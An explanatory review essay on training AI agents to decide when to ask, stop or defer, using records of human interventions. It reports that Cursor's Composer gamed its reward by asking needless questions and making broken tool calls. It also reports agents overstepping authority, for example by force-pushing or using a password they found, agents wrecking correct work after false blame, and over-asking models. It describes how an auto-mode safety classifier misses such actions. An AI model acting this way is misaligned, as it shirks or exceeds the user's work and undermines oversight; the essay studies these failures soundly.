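Guo and colleagues trained two open models on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251. They measured step accuracy, the share of steps on which a model correctly predicted whether the person would intervene. Gemma 27B rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, and the smaller LLaVA 8B from 18.3% to 81.7%. They report these gains as an improvement of 61.4–63.4%, meaning percentage points.

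Gemma started so low because the untuned model would have asked at almost nine steps in ten. Untuned models often step in too readily. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared people and language models that watched a student work on brain teasers, and found that the models intervened more often and much earlier. Much of Gemma's improvement from training therefore came from asking less.

A rule of never asking also scores 85.3%, because people intervened at only 37 of the 251 test steps. The table compares that rule with three alternatives, using counts calculated from the rates that Guo and colleagues report. F1 combines the share of questions that matched an intervention with the share of interventions that the questions covered.

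| Rule or model | Questions | Interventions caught | Needless questions | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always ask | 251 | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Tuned Gemma 27B | 16 | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.302 |
| Untuned Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 21 | 74 | 64.1% | 0.318 |

The tuned Gemma got as many steps right as the rule that never asks, because its eight needless questions cancelled out its eight correct ones. It missed the other 29 of the 37 interventions. Gemini had a slightly higher F1 without any training on the dataset, though it was given two examples in its prompt and was allowed to reason.

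Which of the four is best depends on how harmful a missed intervention is compared with a needless question. Never asking is best if a miss is less harmful. The tuned Gemma is best when a miss is between one and about five times as bad, Gemini when it is between about five and nine times as bad, and always asking beyond that. Training was therefore useful only for a narrow range of fairly minor mistakes. These limits are uncertain because the test included only 37 interventions. The share of interventions that the tuned model would catch in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 37%.

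Guo and colleagues prefer a timing measure that rewards a model for asking at the exact step where the person intervened and penalises earlier false alarms. On this measure the tuned Gemma scored 0.303, just above the untuned Claude 4 Sonnet at 0.293. Letting Claude or Gemini reason first made their timing worse. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that people often intervene by intuition, so a model that looks for a logical justification asks too late.

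They then built the predictor into the browser extension, so that the agent asked only when it predicted an intervention. Sixteen people tried it, four of them from the original group. Their ratings on six questions about usefulness, control and speed were on average 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of the original system.

Good timing is only one possible explanation for the higher ratings. The 12 new participants had never used the original system, and the study did not randomly assign people to systems. With the new extension, people also no longer had to watch every step. The study did not include an agent that asked equally rarely but at random moments, which might have pleased participants just as much. The ratings also don't measure whether the agent made more mistakes that nobody noticed.

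### Whose habits the model learns

Everyone in CowCorpus did the same ten standard tasks with the same agent, but some people stepped in often and others not at all, so much of the difference probably came from the people rather than the tasks. To see whether a model could learn a particular group's style of stepping in, Guo and colleagues trained the LLaVA model further on each of three groups separately. The Hands-on and Collaborative models each predicted their own group better than the other models did. The Hands-on model also predicted the Takeover group best, probably because the Takeover data contained only 11 interventions.

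This is direct evidence that a model can learn a reviewer's style from the record. It does not show whether any of the styles was appropriate, because nobody independently judged which steps needed a person. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who rarely intervene might benefit from a model trained on those who intervene often, whose records mark the agent's errors more clearly. That would help if the Hands-on users noticed errors that others missed, but if they were just fussier, it would impose their preferences on everyone else.

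Because Guo and colleagues excluded the Hands-off group, the general model's training data included no users who did not want to be asked. Researchers also exclude data at the other extreme. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, one annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions as calling for clarification, although the instructions said interventions should be the exception. The researchers discarded these labels and had the annotator start again with clearer instructions. Both exclusions are defensible, but they partly determine how often a model will ask, even before it is trained.

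Personal habits are easier to predict when the question is always the same. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether a hypothetical assistant could share various kinds of personal data. They then gave a language model some of each person's answers, along with predictions based on similar people, and had it predict the rest. The model was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% on the quarter of requests it was most confident about. Always predicting "allow" would have been right about 69% of the time.

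Most of this success came from having the person's earlier answers. Without any, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always predicting "allow". Adding answers to one to four earlier queries raised this to 77.7%.

But when the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues trained the model only on firm answers, and among the firm answers about such data, "always share" was about three times as common as "never share". A model that predicts these choices accurately will repeat the mistake of sharing unnecessary data, and doing so will raise its accuracy score.

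Hospitals face a similar problem with software that warns clinicians about risky prescriptions. According to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), clinicians override 49–96% of alerts, often for good reasons but sometimes with serious or fatal results. One proposed remedy is to suppress alerts based on how each prescriber has responded to earlier ones. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that single-site studies have shown this to be feasible. If a tired doctor dismisses an important kind of alert, such a system could learn to hide it. The doctor would then stop seeing those alerts, so the log would gain no new responses that could correct the mistake.

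### Planting a known bias

The cleanest test of copying would be to give a reviewer a known bias, train a model on the resulting interventions and measure how much of the bias the model reproduces. No one appears to have published such an experiment on AI agents, but two economists have done something similar with police searches.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, used records of more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme. They assumed that an officer searches someone if the chance of finding contraband seems high enough, and that a biased officer requires a lower chance for African Americans. To simulate different degrees of bias, they removed the results of selected searches, as if those searches had never happened, and trained models on each version of the data.

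The effect of the officers' bias depended on what the model predicted. As the bias increased, a model that predicted whether the officer would search rated more African Americans as high-risk. A model that predicted whether a search would find contraband, trained only on searches that took place, rated fewer as high-risk. Rambachan and Roth call this second effect *bias reversal*. Biased officers search African Americans on weaker grounds, so those searches find contraband less often, and African Americans look less risky in the data.

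An agent's log can produce both effects. Suppose a reviewer distrusts the programming language Perl, and refuses a Perl script if its risk of causing harm is at least 10%, but a Python script only if its risk is at least 30%. In each language, the agent proposes 100 scripts: 10 with a 50% risk, 20 with a 20% risk and 70 with a 2% risk. The reviewer therefore refuses 30 Perl scripts and 10 Python scripts. The reviewer can tell the three risk levels apart, but the log does not contain the information needed to do so.

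| What the model learns to predict | Python | Perl |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10% | 30% |
| Harm, based on approved scripts only | 6% | 2% |
| Harm, with every refused script counted as harmful | 15.4% | 31.4% |
| True risk of harm | 10.4% | 10.4% |

A model trained to predict interventions learns the reviewer's distrust of Perl. A model trained on the harm that approved scripts caused instead learns to rate Perl as the safer language, because the reviewer approved only the safest Perl scripts. Training on outcomes rather than the reviewer's decisions therefore does not remove the bias if the reviewer still determines which outcomes anyone sees. Filling in the missing outcomes with whatever the reviewer's decisions imply brings the original bias back, as Rambachan and Roth found with the police data.

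The amount of bias that passes into a model also depends on what the model can see. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a formula for this from the example of job or college applications. Suppose the people who rate applications add *b* to every man's score and subtract *b* from every woman's. The bias of a model trained on these scores then grows by

2*b* × *d*,

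where *d* is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man changes when the same application is made to look male instead of female. If *b* is 5 points and *d* is 0.4, the model inherits 4 of the 10 points. If the application contains no trace of gender, *d* is 0 and the model inherits nothing. A script's language is obvious from its text, so a reviewer's distrust of Perl would pass on almost in full. The proposed remedy is to replace the raw text with scores on written criteria, which reveal less about the group.

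*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) also planted biases in human preference data used to train language models. It flipped 6.56% of the labels so that longer answers won and, in a separate experiment, 4.17% so that more flattering answers won. The aim was to test whether a statistical method could find the flipped labels, not to measure how strongly the trained model came to favour long or flattering answers.

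Even a perfect reviewer does not guarantee a good result. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) used a program that always knew the right answer as the reviewer. An agent received a one-line request, such as to send a particular draft, and a list of three items, and had to act or ask one question. When the request was clear, the untrained models asked between 36% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. The program replaced each needless question with the right action, and the researchers trained five models on these corrections and on examples of the models' own correct replies.

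Standard fine-tuning on the corrections greatly reduced needless questions. But in all three runs with Qwen2.5-3B and one with Mistral-Nemo-12B, the model also stopped asking more than 10 of about 100 questions that it should have asked because the request was ambiguous. The reviewer had made no mistakes, so the loss came from how the training used the corrections. Zavattari and colleagues had people check the program's verdicts, and the people mostly agreed, but the method has not yet been tested on logs of real human interventions.

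### A check based on written criteria

Some developers avoid imitating reviewers. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) predict whether an agent will recover from an error on its own, so that people can concentrate on the errors where it won't. Others write rules for what the system should stop. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counts nine studies in which a system learned when and how to intervene and six that used rules or thresholds. Rules are easier to inspect, but they tend to fail when conditions change.

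Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, combines written criteria with a language model classifier that interprets them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than twenty default rules for what to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logging and sending data to a service that the user never mentioned. Users can change the rules and add exceptions. Many actions skip the classifier, such as reading files and editing those inside the project folder.

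The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving something. It removed the output because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

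The check has two stages. In the first, the model immediately answers yes or no, and it is instructed to block the action if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision.

| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
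| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but exceeds its authority, for example by using a password it happened to find. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. This can still be worthwhile because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 780 false alarms for every additional miss.

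False alarms are also less disruptive here than they would be with a human reviewer, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. A person has to decide only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the agent defers mostly to the classifier.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the agent might then force-push, overwriting the history of the shared code. The request is related to the force-push but does not authorise it. Similarly, approving one deletion does not authorise all later ones. The classifier finds something that looks like consent and does not check whether it covers the action. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but every change did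 more harm than good.

The problem is hard to avoid because the classifier needs the user's messages to recognise real consent. A version that was given only the agent's commands had the fewest misses, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A model trained on users' approvals would probably mistake earlier consent for permission to run a new command even more often. People who click "approve" by habit will approve the next command too, so one approval predicts another in their logs.

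The 17% figure also depends partly on the reviewers. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. The sample is also small, so the true miss rate for actions like these 52 could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which they attribute to the different kind of work. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

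Written criteria work best when the company and the user agree on what counts as harm. They are less useful for the preferences that led many people in CowCorpus to step in. One participant's agent had to buy toothpaste, and no general rule could have determined which brand to choose. In such cases the user's decisions are the best available evidence of their preferences, and a model that copies the user's habits is doing what the user wants.

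## How correction data makes agents too timid or too bold

The same intervention record can make one agent too timid and another too bold, depending on which parts of the record they learn from. *Timidity* means asking, stopping or avoiding action more often than the stakes and the odds of error justify. Reviewers object to bad actions but seldom to needless pauses, so an agent that learns only from objections has little reason to act. Reviewers also let most steps pass, so an agent that learns from every step will learn that carrying on is nearly always right, and may do so when it should ask.

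### How much an intervention counts

Suppose reviewers intervene at 3% of steps. A developer trains a classifier to predict interventions, and the agent asks whenever the output is above 50%. Very few steps are that likely to draw an intervention, so the agent almost never asks. A common remedy is to give each intervention a weight *w* in training, as if it had happened *w* times. A step with a true probability *p* of intervention then gets the output

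*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*),

which is above 50% when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *w*).

The cut-off is 50% with a weight of 1 and 3% with a weight of about 32. The table shows both cut-offs applied to 1,000 invented steps.

| Step | Number | Chance of intervention | Weight 1 | Weight 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files | 10 | 60% | Ask | Ask |
| Installs a package | 140 | 10% | Continue | Ask |
| Anything else | 850 | 1.2% | Continue | Continue |

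The unweighted agent asks 10 questions and covers about 6 of the 30 interventions. The weighted agent asks 150 and covers about 20.

Developers often choose a weight of 32 without considering the consequences. It is the ratio of steps without an intervention to steps with one (97 to 3), and many machine-learning tools offer this "balanced" weighting as a standard option. If every intervention marked a real mistake, a weight of 32 would be right when a mistake is 33 times as bad as a question. For a mistake four times as bad, the weight should be 3. Balanced weighting depends on how rare interventions are, so a reviewer who steps in at 10% of steps produces an agent that treats mistakes as 10 times as bad as questions. If the reviewer steps in at 1% of steps, the agent treats mistakes as 100 times as bad.

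Weighting also spoils calibration, because the model outputs about 50% for a step with a 3% chance of intervention. A developer can avoid this by training without weights and lowering the cut-off instead.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training a model for the coding tool Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Its simplified example sets an explicit cut-off, under which the model should show a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance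 rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the extra restraint did little harm.

### When asking is free

A programmer loses little when no suggestion appears, but an agent that stops to ask holds up the work. Cursor also trains a coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions, and part of its reward depends on the edits it makes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The reward never came to favour editing again, so the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if the developers had not noticed and changed the reward. If an agent loses nothing by asking, the escalation threshold rises to 100%, and the agent should ask whenever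 it has any doubt.

Composer also began to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Its developers had been discarding training examples that contained such calls, so those examples could not count against it. The developers fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Dropping entries from a log can therefore give an agent a way to avoid work, even when it looks like harmless cleaning.

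Cursor could see the editing rate fall, but needless questions are harder to identify because an agent that always asks leaves no evidence of how its own choice would have turned out. An agent that is too bold at least makes mistakes that someone may notice.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem in robot training. Its software decides whether a robot should act alone or follow one of two automatic helpers. The helpers do better at first, so the software might keep choosing them and never collect evidence that the robot has improved. The method therefore reserves periods in which the robot has to act alone. These grow longer after several successes, and shorter if the robot strays too far or a person has to step in for safety. Across five tasks, the robot succeeded 89.7% of the time with a human intervention rate of 0.77%, compared with at least 14.3% for the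 three other methods tested. The helpers account for part of that difference, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the solo periods. A developer of a coding agent could do something similar by letting the agent act alone, in a disposable copy of the project, at a random sample of the steps where it would normally ask.

### Imitating the correction

Robotics researchers have tried several ways to train robots on takeovers, and each makes a different assumption about the reviewer. The oldest is to copy what the reviewer does. When a robot has learned only from demonstrations, one small mistake can put it in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a larger one. In theory, its total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

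DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, reduces this to growth in proportion to the length. The robot acts, an expert labels each position it reached with the action they would have taken, and the robot trains again on the enlarged data. But the expert gives these labels without being fully in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this can be unsafe and is likely to make the labels worse, because people perceive a lag between their actions and the machine's response. Its method lets the expert take over whenever they choose, and the robot learns from what the expert does while in control. This method did better than DAgger and plain imitation in simulated and real driving.

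DAgger assumes that the expert's answers are close to the best possible. HG-DAgger also needs the expert to take over whenever something is going wrong. If the expert misses a dangerous action, the data contain no correction for it, and the robot stays too bold. If the expert takes over at the slightest wobble and drives at half speed, the robot learns to drive just as cautiously.

Even a correction that prevents an accident can teach the wrong lesson. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, imagine a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of learning to avoid the situation.

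### Penalising the intervention

RLIF uses the timing of interventions as its training signal. The step just before a person takes over receives a reward of −1 and every other step receives 0, so reinforcement learning favours behaviour that leads to as few takeovers as possible. The penalty also affects earlier steps, because the algorithm includes later rewards at a discount. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an action that makes a penalty certain five steps later is worth −0.59. The car can therefore learn to avoid the situation that led to the braking.

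The method relies on people being better at noticing mistakes than at correcting them. In simulation, Luo and colleagues modelled a reviewer who acts by one standard and judges by another, often better one. This reviewer steps in, for example, 95% of the time when their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a margin δ, and 5% of the time otherwise. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also tested a reviewer who stepped in at random. The table gives results for the least skilled reviewers, with a reference expert's performance set to 100.

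| Task | Reviewer's own skill | RLIF, timing follows mistakes | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Robots far surpassed the reviewers who trained them when the timing of interventions was informative, but the walking robot did no better than its reviewer when the timing was random. RLIF also worked when a real person supervised a robot arm. Within six rounds of practice, or about 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

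A theorem explains the advantage over imitation. Let *V*\* be the best achievable long-run reward, *V*_act the reward from the reviewer's own actions, and *V*_judge the reward from the standard by which the reviewer judges. If timing follows the rule above, RLIF's shortfall from *V*\* is at most

min(*V*\* − *V*_act, *V*\* − *V*_judge) + δε / (1 − γ),

where ε measures how often the robot departs from the reviewer's choices and γ is the discount. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only *V*\* − *V*_act, so a clumsy reviewer with good judgement helps RLIF more. The last term grows with δ, because a reviewer who tolerates larger mistakes leaves more of them unpenalised.

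Real reviewers usually err in a consistent direction, which can do more damage than interventions at random times. When they stop harmless commands that look alarming, the agent learns to avoid those commands and becomes timid. It stays bold about any kind of danger they overlook, because the dangerous action gets the same reward of 0 as a safe one. Waiting also gets 0 unless someone takes over to move the task along. Because the reward depends on interventions rather than mistakes, an agent might gain as much by preventing people from intervening as by behaving well.

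### Modelling why the reviewer did nothing

HG-DAgger learns nothing from the steps at which the reviewer stayed out, and RLIF gives them all the same reward. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat inaction as evidence about the robot's behaviour. They point out that a person is more likely to step in when a robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one. The decision depends on what the person expects the robot to do, how bad that would be, and how much effort it takes to intervene. If the person would choose action *a* in situation *s*, MILE estimates the probability of an intervention as

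Φ( *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q̂*(*s*) − *c* ).

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the person's own action, *Q̂*(*s*) is the average value of what the person expects the robot to do, and *c* is the effort of stepping in. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Suppose the person's action is worth 2 more than what they expect from the robot. If the effort is 1, the person steps in with probability Φ(1), or 84%, so their inaction is good evidence that the robot was doing well. If the effort is 3, the person steps in only 16% of the time, so their inaction is weak evidence that the robot was doing well.

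During training, MILE learns the robot's behaviour and a separate model of what the person expects from the robot. In a test with one person and a real robot arm, the robot learned to put a block through a matching hole with 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. In a study with ten participants, who intervened 30–40% of the time, MILE predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network or a rule that always predicted no intervention.

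Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people have an accurate picture of the robot, and that their model uses only the current situation. A person who trusts the robot too much will let bad actions pass, and MILE will count this as approval, which makes the robot too bold. A person who underestimates the robot will take over when it was about to do the right thing, which can make it timid.

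The formula also has no term for whether the person is looking. Clicking "No" on a permission prompt takes almost no effort, so *c* would be low, and MILE would treat every approval as strong evidence that the command was good, even if the user hadn't read it.

### Interventions that follow a stall

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked such assumptions against what people do. Eight participants with experience controlling robots supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, in 24 runs totaling about 200,000 recorded steps. To score each action, the researchers trained a near-optimal controller for each task and used its estimates of how close the arm was to success.

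The arm's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. The difference lay in its recent progress. People tended to step in after the arm had stalled or lost ground over a series of steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore built a simulated reviewer who is likely to intervene when

*V*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₋ₖ) < δ,

where *V* is the estimated closeness to success, *k* is the number of steps the reviewer looks back, and δ is the least progress they will accept. On data held back from fitting, this rule found 61% of the interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on the current action alone. It was still a weak predictor, because people intervened at only 17.5% of the steps it picked out.

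RLIF may therefore often penalize a step that was no worse than the ones around it. But people who supervise robots evidently object to delay, since they take over when a robot hesitates. When a coding agent asks a needless question, users usually just answer it. Training on robot records may therefore encourage timidity less than training on logs of permission prompts.

The corrections were often poor. On average, participants' actions during interventions led to paths 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for actions in demonstrations. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the arm ended up further from success. The person's action was better than the arm's in only 52–70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Some people may have been following a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side, but an arm that imitated them closely would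 still learn a confusing mixture of the two plans.

Q-OIL uses corrections as hints about where to explore. An action taken under human control earns a bonus *b* on top of the task's reward *r*. This could teach a robot arm to make mistakes that prompt a person to take over, because reinforcement learning passes rewards back to the steps that led to them. Suppose the arm drops a pen, a person takes over, and the bonus is 0.5. With a discount of 0.9, the bonus makes dropping the pen worth 0.45 more.

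The remedy uses two *critics*, networks that estimate how much reward will follow from an action. They learn from different targets:

- task critic: *r* + γ × (the task critic's estimate for the next step)
- optimistic critic: *r* + *b* + γ × (the task critic's estimate for the next step)

The arm chooses its actions with the optimistic critic, so the person's correction still earns the 0.5 bonus. But both critics estimate future value with the task critic, which is trained without the bonus, so the arm gains nothing by dropping the pen. As interventions become rarer, the two critics converge.

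Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL learned best, and RLIF did not learn within the allotted steps. On two real tasks that required both arms, Q-OIL also beat a method that combined imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning. Q-OIL packed a bottle into a bag in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for the other method, and poured coffee beans successfully in 70%, compared with 30%, though the pouring test had only ten attempts. It also used less human control on both tasks. These results require a signal that the task has succeeded, which many logs of coding agents lack.

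### Late and inconsistent corrections

A person who waits to see whether a robot recovers will often step in late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) saw late takeovers while collecting data for *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. Some reviewers failed to react in time, and others gave the simulated car a chance to correct itself and took over too late to prevent a crash. If a person takes over just before the car hits a tree, the car learns to swerve away from trees but not to stay on the road. Delays may also grow as an agent improves, because people come to trust it.

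Blaming only the last step before a late takeover leaves the car too bold about the early drift, while blaming the whole preceding stretch makes it timid about driving that was safe. Zhu and colleagues try to locate the mistake by comparing stretches. They assume that a reviewer steps in when the errors in a recent stretch add up to more than the reviewer's tolerance, which rises when the reviewer is distracted. They also assume that the reviewer can say afterwards roughly how late they were. Under these assumptions, a stretch that made even a distracted reviewer step in must contain more error than one an attentive reviewer let pass.

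From many such pairs, a model learns a cost for every action. If *C_A* and *C_B* are the total costs of two stretches, it estimates the probability that *A* is the worse one as

*e*^(*C_A*) / (*e*^(*C_A*) + *e*^(*C_B*)).

Totals of 3 and 1 give 88%. The car then trains to imitate the reviewer where the reviewer drove, and to avoid penalized actions everywhere. In simulated driving and a simulated walking robot, this reduced crashes without reducing performance. But Zhu and colleagues warn that setting the penalties too high makes the car overly conservative. The method also assumes the reviewer makes no errors, which was far from true of the participants in the Q-OIL study.

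*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a robot depart from the reviewer's actions where the reviewer seems unsure. In one task, the robot hangs up a decorative knot. People pick up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements vary when the work requires precision. The method estimates the reviewer's average action and its spread σ in each situation, and keeps the robot's action within κσ of that average, where κ is a constant. If κ is 2, the robot must stay within 2 millimetres of the average when the spread is 1 millimetre, and within 20 when the spread is 10. Within that range, the robot follows its own estimate of what will succeed.

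The robot reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, a leading method that does not adjust for the reviewer's uncertainty. But if someone always brakes too early, their corrections also vary little, so the robot would have to copy the early braking almost exactly.

### Giving in to a false objection

An agent can also defer too much after it has acted, by abandoning correct work because someone objects to it. Suppose a user tells an agent to stop because its command is wrong. The agent should stop whether or not the user is right, but it should lower its confidence in the command only as much as the objection warrants.

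Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a command was right, and the user objects to it. If this user objects to 50% of wrong commands and 5% of right ones, the probability that the command was right falls to 47%. If the user objects equally often to right and wrong commands, it stays at 90%. The agent should stop in both cases, but in the second it should also say that it still thinks the command was right, so that the user can check. An agent that agrees with every objection looks deferential but withholds its honest opinion from the user.

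*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models judge whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, was genuine. Each model judged every review under four conditions, for 4,800 judgements in all: it answered once, answered again after "Are you sure?", answered again after the user contradicted it, or listed reasons for and against before a final verdict.

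The models changed 4–11% of their verdicts when the user asked if they were sure, and 15.5–34% when the user contradicted them. On average, contradiction turned 19.4% of all answers from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell in every model, from an average of 60.4% to 54.2%. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because the changed answers should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, not 6.

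Some of this yielding was reasonable. The user always took the opposite view, so the user was right whenever the model had been wrong. One model had been right only 51.5% of the time, so it had little reason to insist on its answers. The models are also old by now (they include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and used no tools. Despite its title, the study measures models' answers under repeated questioning rather than agents' actions.

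Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured both in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each of their 365 tasks, an agent has correct work that it either did itself or inherited from an earlier session. It then sees a false claim, in a message, file or other signal, that this work caused a later problem. The agent can see why the work was done that way, but it cannot access the facts that would show whether the claim is true. The claim doesn't include a remedy, so an agent that changes the work is not obeying an order. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

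The table gives results for 7 of the 14 models tested in Claude Code. Another language model judged whether the agent had accepted the blame, and it agreed with experts in 85% of the runs they checked. A replay of later events showed whether the work still functioned.

| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
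| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Hy3 | 17.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

An agent's statements are a poor guide to its actions. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work more than twice as often as it accepted blame. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that a website's security certificate had no replacement, then removed the setting that connected the certificate to the site, which took the site off HTTPS. When the same model ran in a different agent program, Hermes, it accepted blame in 54.9% of runs but caused damage about as often as before. Training an agent only to stop apologising might therefore not reduce its harmful edits.

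An agent could plausibly learn this fault from intervention records. After a user objects, the next logged event is usually a change to the work. Sessions in which the agent kept its work unchanged and turned out to be right are probably rare. An agent that imitates the log would learn to change its work after any objection, and a penalty for repeated objections would encourage the same behavior. Neither Jittham nor Mao and colleagues trained models on such records, so nobody has yet shown that this happens.

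Mao and colleagues also tested three safeguards against this damage, using two models in four agent programs. Without a safeguard, the agents damaged the work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before any reversal of verified work cut the rate to 13.2%. A gate that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut it to 11.9%. Turning on the gate only when the agent already seemed to be giving in cut it to 10.8%.

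Every accusation in these tasks is false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would get a perfect score. The written rule could also go too far in ordinary use, because an agent that took it literally would refuse a direct order to undo its work until the user produced evidence. The gate avoids this because the user only has to confirm the order.

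## What happens when people and models share decisions

One reason to train a model to defer is that the model and a person might make better decisions together than either would alone. Researchers call this *complementarity* or *synergy*. Suppose a model alone is right in 80% of cases, a person alone in 75%, and the two together in 78%. The model has helped the person, but this isn't complementarity because the model would have done better alone.

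People and models can complement each other only if each gets some cases right that the other gets wrong. Doctors and diagnostic models seem to meet this condition. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and models were more accurate than either alone, because people and models made systematically different errors that cancelled out. Such groups pool several answers to the same case. Deferral is harder because the system has to estimate, before asking the person, which of them is more likely to be right.

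### How often teams beat their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compares results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

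Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The table shows how the second comparison varied.

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
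| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. The effect of relative skill is much clearer. In one of the experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

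In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect across four results was positive (0.22) but not statistically significant. The meta-analysis therefore provides a lot of evidence about AI advice but very little about deferral.

Recchia and colleagues note that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. However, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger synthesis of experiments with generative AI, found a loss again. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. Teams beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, teams fell 0.35 short of their better member. This does not establish that teams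 have got worse since the earlier study, because the margins of error overlap.

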